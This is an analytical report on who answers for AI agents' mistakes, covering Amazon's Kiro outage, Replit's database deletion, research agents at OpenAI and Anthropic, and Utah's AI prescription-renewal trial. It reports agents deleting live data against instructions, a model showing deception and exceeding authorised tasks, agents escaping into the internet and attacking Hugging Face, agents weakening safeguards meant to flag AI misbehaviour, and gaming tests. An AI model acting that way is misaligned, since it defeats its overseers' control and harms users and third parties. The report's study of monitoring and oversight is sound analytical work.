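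If a careful engineer would have done the same as Kiro, the main fault was in the access controls, and whoever set up the role or failed to review it should explain. If not, the access controls were still at fault, but there are more people to question, including the engineer who let Kiro work unattended, the managers who let agents use engineers' roles, and the team that built Kiro. All of them presumably work for Amazon. For a customer who could not open Cost Explorer, it makes no difference whether the cause was user error or AI, because Amazon ran the service, employed the engineer and developed the agent.

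It makes a large difference to Amazon's business because, as GeekWire notes, Amazon both uses agentic tools and sells them to AWS customers. If the December outage was the user's error because users must configure what Kiro can do, then a customer whose Kiro agent deletes a live database has presumably made a user error too. The deployer would have to answer for the inherited permissions, and the developer could say the tool worked as designed. That seems too generous to the developer, which can choose whether its agent runs with the user's credentials or requires a role of its own.

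It is also unclear who the "user" was. Employees do not usually set the limits of their own access. If an administrator made the role too broad, the engineer may have made no mistake in using it, and the administrator who made the mistake may never have used Kiro.

### The engineer's position

Whether the engineer was in a moral crumple zone depends on facts that Amazon has not disclosed. The term would fit if she did not know how broad her role was and had little chance of stopping the deletion. It would fit better still if her managers had pressed her to use the agent. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon has been pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools. Last Week in AWS's opinion piece *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* accuses the company of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect an AI product, and observes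 that AWS does not normally publish rebuttals about routine outages. Amazon's wording resembles what Elish describes, since the company clears the technology by pointing to the nearest human.

The term would not fit an engineer who knew she had unusual access and turned off Kiro's prompt anyway. She would have had the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, and it would be fair to ask her to explain. An engineer who approved the deletion without reading it would be a harder case. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved dangerous commands, but a professional working on a live system would have had more reason to read what she was approving.

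Amazon did not name the engineer, and none of the press accounts mentions a punishment. Amazon seems to have explained the outage mainly inside the company, where it posted a postmortem and reviews incidents through a procedure called Correction of Error. That may well be accountability in Bovens's sense, if managers can question the teams and impose consequences. Outsiders learn much less, and The Stack notes that only about one AWS incident a year gets a full public postmortem. Amazon explained more in response to the newspaper's questions, but it could choose which ones to answer.

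After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error, but a second reviewer is a standard remedy for user error. Still, the new rule implies that one person's mistake should not have been enough to take down a service, which is a criticism of AWS's procedures more than of the engineer.

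Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have so much access without peer review, whether or not they use AI. But The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer under its peer review rule, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access once and the agent then uses it for an hour, nobody has reviewed the agent's individual commands. Even a colleague who sees each command may not examine it. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, only 48% said they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it, according to TechTarget.

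### The retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site, which a different part of the company runs, had more serious outages in early March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, Amazon lost a further 6.3 million orders in another outage on 5 March. That outage lasted about six hours, and some shoppers could not check out or see prices.

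Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, devoted part of a weekly meeting on 10 March to the outages. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The deletion is weak evidence either way, since people remove claims that are wrong as well as claims that are embarrassing. According to CNBC, Treadwell also wrote that the company had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI.

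In another correction on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the outages reviewed at the meeting had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The statement covers outages from a single week, while the briefing note described several months, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

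Amazon's further claim that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI" is less convincing. The tool presented the wiki's contents as advice and the engineer acted on it, although the wiki might also have misled an engineer who read it directly. On ExxonMobil's scale this was only an A2 use, in which software advises and a person acts. The engineer had the formal authority, but the tool had some effective authority over the result. Limiting the tool's permissions would not have helped, because the engineer used her own. Amazon acknowledged this time that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

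The Financial Times had also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, that these engineers do not need such approval, and its correction of 11 March said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

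Amazon did tighten its approval requirements in another way. Internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV reported that engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change. They also had to document it and pass automated reliability checks. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from Business Insider's reporting, adds that in some of the failures a two-person approval requirement had been "either lacking or bypassed". The reset appears to have covered critical changes whether or not AI had helped to write them, which would explain how Amazon could add approvals and still truthfully deny a rule about AI. The reset would have expired in June unless Amazon extended it, whereas Amazon gave no end date for AWS's peer-review requirement.

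A general rule is easier to apply than one for AI-assisted changes, because nobody has to decide how much help from an AI tool counts. But either kind gives reviewers more to do, and Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E falls as each reviewer's queue grows. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who said that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's opinion, but if it is even partly right, requiring a second signature may add another person to blame but not much protection.

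### When the user is a customer

Replit, a much smaller company whose agent builds software from written descriptions, responded differently to a similar failure in July 2025. Its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying the product and had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating its agent's development databases from live ones. It could have said that Lemkin had given an experimental tool too much access, much as Amazon said its engineer's role had. But Lemkin was a customer who could complain in public and take his business elsewhere, while an AWS engineer who disagreed with Amazon's account could hardly do either.

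Some users accept the blame. According to Nolan, an engineer named Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. A set-up mistake on a new laptop had left the agent unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS's support staff, and later wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out changes from start to finish. He had chosen to let the agent run without checks, so he clearly had the control that the AWS engineer may have lacked.

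## AI research agents inside AI companies

AI companies use agents in their own research to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models. Amazon also used Kiro, which it had developed, but Cost Explorer had customers who could notice an outage. An agent that works only on a company's next model has no customers, so fewer outsiders can notice a mistake or ask about it.

### What the companies delegate

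By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September. OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. Agent use grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of agent use. According to OpenAI, its staff still choose the research priorities and which results to follow up, and they alone decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

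That describes formal authority, and there is little evidence that it matches effective authority. OpenAI measured the agents' work in tokens, the units of text that a model produces. A recommendation to abandon an experiment might take one line, while its code takes thousands. Agents could therefore have considerable influence on which ideas researchers pursue and still produce very little "planning" text. A researcher who chooses between two results that agents have produced and analysed is in the position of the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who decides well only if she knows enough to disagree.

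OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers assign to agents.

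The rates also vary with the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A company that used these rates to decide what to delegate would hand over monitoring first. Monitoring is a form of oversight, so a person who relies on an agent for it can step in only when the agent reports a problem.

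Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development". However, in a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the coding agents. Any manager there can presumably still order a team to stop using agents, but these answers suggest that doing so would hurt the team about as much as losing 40% of its staff.

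Anthropic has also delegated a good deal of product work. According to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Claude Tag, an agent that works through the chat program Slack, accounts for 65% of the product code changes that the Claude Code team merges. The figure does not show how closely anyone read those changes.

### How many agents one person can supervise

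In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result in number theory. One researcher had directed dozens of agents for 11 days. The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026). The researcher would have needed about 150 days to read them at one line a second without sleep.

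In management, the span of control is the number of subordinates one person can direct. For agents, the time available to check each action sets a rough limit. If N agents each take r actions an hour, a person who does nothing but watch them has 3,600/(N × r) seconds per action. In the table, each agent takes 60 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to check an action properly. These figures and the team sizes of 4 and 30 are invented.

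| Agents | Actions per hour | Seconds available per action | Share one person could check properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | 15 | 50% |
| 30 | 1,800 | 2 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 0.06 | 0.2% |

The last column gives the highest possible value of E, the chance that the reviewer knows enough to judge a given action. The refund desk's reviewer managed one request in five, a higher share than a researcher with 30 agents could manage. Agents also work through the night, and counting those hours would cut each share by about two-thirds for a person who works eight hours a day.

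At the same hypothetical rate, OpenAI's average of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday leaves about 19 seconds per action. But use is very uneven. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 of agent time a day at list prices, nearly ten times the median.

The row for 1,000 agents corresponds to a real experiment. Martin and colleagues asked 1,000 agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem again, this time with no researcher steering them. People supplied 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, some definitions and 47 results from the earlier proof. One agent led and assigned work to 999 helpers, who were instructed to take unclear tasks to the lead. The only further encouragement was 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. The team finished in 28.7 hours, and its proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

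Nobody could have approved each of this team's actions. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, much as in Claude Code's auto mode, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The agents worked in closed environments without internet access. The people who designed these limits made their decisions before the run began, and the lead agent decided which agent did what during the run.

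Fermat's Last Theorem suits this arrangement unusually well. Lean rejects an invalid proof however many agents wrote it, so a mathematician mainly needs to check that the statements mean what they should, and a person can read 60 of them in an afternoon. Most research has no such checker. An agent can report that a new training method works when it has only exploited a flaw in the test, and someone has to look at the details to find out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes a broader version of this point, that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient.

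If people can't watch the agents, a company might hope the agents will watch each other. That depends on whether agents that behave well alone still behave well in a team.

### Why teams of agents overlook harm

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model. They used five Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. In each of the two main tasks, they asked for a program that met a safety goal and a business goal, but made it impossible to meet both. They measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

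The first task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting the safety goal requires catching 27 of the 28 cases, which costs at least $1,445 per patient even if the program treats nobody by mistake. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases.

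In the other task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 out of 90 news articles, with a safety goal of at most 5% misinformation and a target of five million views. The views target was unreachable, since even the 50 most-viewed articles would have attracted only 4.3 million, and 72% of those were misinformation. The safety goal was also unreachable, although the paper does not mention this. Half of the 90 articles were false, so any list of 50 had to include at least five false ones, or 10%.

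In one arrangement, a single agent did the whole job. In the standard team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

The gap between solo and team performance on the sepsis task was widest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model. Its teams' detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the model's rate alone, which meant about 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points lower than the models did alone. So a company that tests a model alone, or tests a team on one task, learns little about how a team will behave on another task.

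Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Each coder took responsibility only for its own module. Often none of them ran the finished program on real data, and when one noticed that patients would die, it was more likely to treat the problem as someone else's or explain it away. Developers usually want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, but the harm arose because nobody had assigned responsibility for the safety of the whole program.

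To test this explanation, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, found harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. The gap shrank to 4 points among runs that matched on all three behaviours, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. Most of the reduction came from matching on whether an agent tried to fix the harm, which suggests that ignoring known harm mattered more than failing to find it.

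The 84% probably deserves some discount. The model that labelled the transcripts knew each run's final safety score. It had to quote evidence for every label, but may still have read a bad run less charitably. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. Better evidence comes from changing how the team worked and seeing whether the gap closed:

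| Arrangement, sepsis task | Safety gain over the standard team, in points | Share of the gain explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat for the whole team | 13 | 74% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Written safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document together | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. They brought teams up to the single agent's standard on the sepsis task, and close to it on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The lead alone usually helped, but its effect varied, and the gain from the group chat could be due to chance. The document had little effect on whether agents tested the program or looked for harm, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious within its own module.

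Adding reviewers, much as Amazon did for its engineers, did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the project manager, each with and without those instructions.

Teams of eleven or twelve agents also wrote consulting proposals, some for dubious clients, such as one that wanted to get around sanctions. Another model graded the ethics of each proposal. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher than the single agent. The gaps on this task were mostly smaller for newer models.

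### A role without a duty to answer

Naming a safety lead changed what the team did, even though the lead could not lose its job, bonus or reputation. One coder was made responsible for the safety of the finished program and told to change any file if necessary. All eight coders already had tools for editing files in a shared workspace, so the lead's technical access probably did not change. It gained a task and permission to work outside its own module.

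Srinivasan and colleagues also tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, in whatever module. This gave all eight the same task and the same permission, and it did not reliably close the gap. Having a single holder of the role seems to matter. (Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility did little for their diagnoses either, in Liu and Wu's experiment.)

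In Bovens's terms, assigning the role was a form of control and did not make the agent accountable. Employees usually have both a role and accountability, so it is hard to tell whether a safety officer checks the brakes because it is her job or because she fears an inquiry. The agents had only the role, and that was enough to produce most of the checking. Companies may therefore gain more from a clear job description, and less from the threat of blame, than they assume. However, software trained to follow instructions could respond to a job description more dependably than people do.

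But having a safety lead does not help a patient whom the program wrongly sends home. Whoever set up the team has to answer any questions about that patient. If naming a safety lead takes little effort and often works, a deployer who doesn't name one should explain why. A lead that may change any file can also do more damage than a coder confined to one module, so the deployer has to answer for granting that access too.

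### The decision to release a model

At AI companies, people still decide whether to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

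In this case, the people with the formal right to decide actually made the decision, at a commercial cost. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged the model against it, as ExxonMobil does when it rates its own systems. If OpenAI had quietly lowered the standard instead, nobody outside the company could have known. A decision against release also doesn't settle what a company's own staff may do with the model, which can still write code and run experiments for them.

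OpenAI has also restricted work on unreleased models. On 20 July, after discovering agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it moved its Astra model to more secure systems because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, Astra-class models' share of the training hardware fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by running other models on the hardware. The restriction slowed research as a whole much less than it slowed work on Astra.

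### Who can question the company

Outsiders have had one close look at how fast such research is moving. METR, the evaluator whose estimate of agents' abilities Anthropic cites, placed staff inside Anthropic from August to October. The staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

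METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If that is roughly right, agents now have a large effect on how quickly the company's models improve, even though people choose the direction.

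Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's stated reason, which was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be very valuable to a competitor and may be dangerous to spread. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made, say whether its findings depended on them, and share its main conclusions freely. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning that depends on it.

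The assessment still revealed information the public would not otherwise have learned. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

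So METR can ask questions and pass judgement, which is most of what Bovens requires of a forum. It can't fine Anthropic or halt its research, and it depended on the company for access. The main consequence it can impose is embarrassment, which may matter to a company that advertises its caution but much less to one that never lets an evaluator in. OpenAI has argued that the law should require AI companies to publicly track how much AI is speeding up their research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

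Courts can impose heavier consequences, but usually only after someone outside the company has been harmed. In November, California sued OpenAI over agents that had been working in the company's research environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of these agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

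California is suing OpenAI under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which allow it to sue even though the agents were not a product and Hugging Face was not their user. It wants civil penalties and a court order requiring safeguards. It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If OpenAI has withheld explanations, a court could order the company to provide them.

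When an AI agent harms only the company that uses it, there may be no plaintiff. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI systems, EconoTimes reports. In the long run, that could matter more than a temporary website problem, because it affects whether staff will notice the next problem. But no customer lost anything, and outsiders know about it because OpenAI chose to publish an incident report.

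## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Doctronic developed the system and runs the service. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the trial was the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI take part legally in decisions about renewals. Utah signed a public contract that sets out when physicians will stop approving each renewal and what checks will remain, whereas an AI company can loosen its supervision of research agents without telling anyone.

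### A promise not to enforce the law

Utah allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, and it did not license Doctronic's software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits the state's licensing division to taking no action against Doctronic for letting the software authorise renewals. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The commitment lasts 12 months, provided Doctronic keeps to the terms. The AI policy office, which Utah's legislature created in 2024 to test AI under relaxed rules, can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason.

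The division also promises not to discipline a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient or other providers.

Utah can relax only its own rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the state's trials do not interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction. This is true in that a state cannot waive federal law, but it doesn't settle whether software that decides on renewals is a device that needs the FDA's permission. If it is, a successful trial in Utah would not by itself make the service lawful.

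### From the patient to the pharmacy

Suppose a woman has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine. She opens a free account with Doctronic, proves her identity through an outside service, and photographs the label on her old bottle. The software reads the label and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

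Otherwise, the system asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. It applies clinical guidelines to either approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer her to a physician. It may not start a new medicine or change a dose. The patient can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The service costs $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore.

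The agreement lists 192 medicines, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The state has since removed two, a headache remedy containing butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. The list excludes controlled substances and, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum also proposes that patients on certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone should have laboratory results on file, so the list evidently included some drugs that need monitoring.

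The memorandum also acknowledges a weakness in the design. Pharmacy records show what a patient collected, but a full medical record might show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The state considered requiring patients to either share their full record or have a free video appointment. It preferred to have Doctronic recommend these options and note why patients declined, because a strict rule would exclude some people who have no regular doctor.

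### Three phases of review

In phase one, a physician reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, the software sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% each month, and there is a quarterly analysis of the cases the software escalated. The physician's role moves from approver to something close to observer on Feng and colleagues' scale.

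Accounts of the trial disagree about how long phase one lasts, and the state has changed the rule since the agreement was signed. Under the original agreement, phase one covers the first 250 patients overall and phase two covers the next 1,000. Dinsmore reports 250 renewals for each class of drug. The state's FAQ now describes 250 prescriptions within each medication group, after which that group can advance if the AI policy office approves. The agreement sorts its medicines into nine classes. If these are the groups, phase one will take at least 2,250 prescriptions to complete.

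The change matters because the original rule let the software qualify for one kind of medicine based on its record with another. If most of the first 250 patients had wanted blood pressure tablets, the software could have begun renewing blood thinners unsupervised after a physician had checked only a few of its blood thinner decisions.

The agreement lists the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass marks. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions. Its system must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in the first 250 cases and 99% in the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Setting pass marks beforehand makes it harder for a regulator to accept whatever result it gets as good enough.

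### The first five months

In May, Utah published Doctronic's results for the trial's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. Either the first or the second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

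Out of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewal for about 720. The first physician approved 655 of these and queried 65. In about 22 of those 65 cases, the second physician was not satisfied either. The software escalated the other 280 requests, and the physicians thought it could have handled about 87 of those itself.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that these figures came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review but does not appear to have published any findings. Before the trial, Doctronic's main evidence was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of them, but urgent care differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

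The way the 97% figure was calculated also favors the software. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had queried, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the other 91% and queried 9% of those, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the recommendations. In *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical licensing board, Utah officials reported that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another. The published percentages are not enough to check this because they include no second opinions on the approvals.

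Even 97% would fall short of Legion's 98% threshold, although the two trials may not measure agreement in the same way.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay and the software failed to ask, the physician might see no problem and approve the renewal. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a physician who reads every file can still have a low E when the file is incomplete. Doctronic could plant errors, as Anthropic did, to measure how many its reviewers catch.

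### What a few hundred cases can prove

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the software found potential weaknesses, but the state concluded that these posed little danger to typical users.

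A clean record in a few hundred cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Let p be the true proportion of renewals that contain a serious error. The chance that n renewals contain no such error is

(1 − p)^n

If the true rate of serious errors were about 1.2%, a physician reviewing 250 renewals would have a 5% chance of finding none. A physician who finds none in 250 cases can thus say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.2%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be 1%, which would mean 1,000 serious errors a year for a service that handled 100,000 renewals.

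The limits for the three phases are as follows, on the assumption that phase three handles 1,000 renewals a month (an invented figure):

| Phase | What physicians review | Highest error rate consistent with finding none | Can review prevent the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 250 cases, before the pharmacy gets them | 1.2% | Yes |
| Two | 1,000 cases, afterwards | 0.3% | Only if the physician reaches the patient in time |
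| Three | 50 to 100 cases a month, afterwards | 6% to 3% in any one month | Rarely |

Physicians would need to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a serious error to show that such errors affect fewer than one in 1,000. Counting cases separately for each medication group increases the total, but each group still starts phase two after only 250 cases. If none of those has a serious error, that shows only that the error rate for the group is below 1.2%.

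These limits assume that the reviewer notices every serious error, that later patients resemble the earlier ones, and that the software stays the same. If she notices only half of the serious errors, a clean record in 250 cases is consistent with a true rate of 2.4%. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates. That would help patients who are waiting for a physician, but the added approvals would be cases the old version would have escalated as doubtful, and physicians' agreement with the old version is little evidence about those. The state has said it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

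Phase three is also a poor way to protect any particular patient, because a 10% sample misses, on average, nine errors in ten. If 20 of a month's 1,000 renewals were dangerous, physicians could expect to see two of them, and the other 18 patients would go on taking the medicine unless somebody else noticed. Sampling is much better at finding a pattern. With 22 errors in a month, a 10% sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one, and over a year the monthly samples would add up to 1,200 cases. This makes phase three a reasonable form of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

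Under the agreement, a second AI model also reviews every conversation, and patients and pharmacists can complain. The second model could catch many errors that the physicians' sample misses, but probably fewer of those caused by something the patient never mentioned. Doctronic could also have physicians read every blood thinner renewal but very few renewals of hay fever tablets. The state's May proposals take a somewhat similar approach. For blood thinners, they include questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician's visit at about day 90, and another review every six months.

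None of these numbers measures how the software compares with a physician, who also makes mistakes. A fair comparison would need the rate of serious errors in ordinary renewals, and the state acknowledges that precise national data on how closely clinicians examine each renewal are limited.

### The board's demand for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend suspending the trial immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live, although Doctronic's proposal had presented the trial as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share the results with it. The board argued that renewals are not clerical work, because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without reassessment can stay on the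 wrong treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

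The first of these replies was a good reason not to stop the trial that week. It is a much weaker defence of the trial as a whole, because phase one is meant to justify ending the review that made that phase safe. The board had asked who would reassess the patient. For phases two and three, the state answered that the software would, with physicians checking some or all of the results later.

The exchange also shows that the AI policy office could halt the trial without giving a reason. The board could not halt it, although it had the most medical knowledge of any public body involved. The office had also chosen the trial, negotiated its terms and promoted it publicly, which might make it slower to cancel. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group, and the state now presents new proposals to the group before approval. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026),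 which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

The state justifies the trial as a way to improve access to medicines. In its May memorandum, it cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and says that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites research linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also miss doses because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription.

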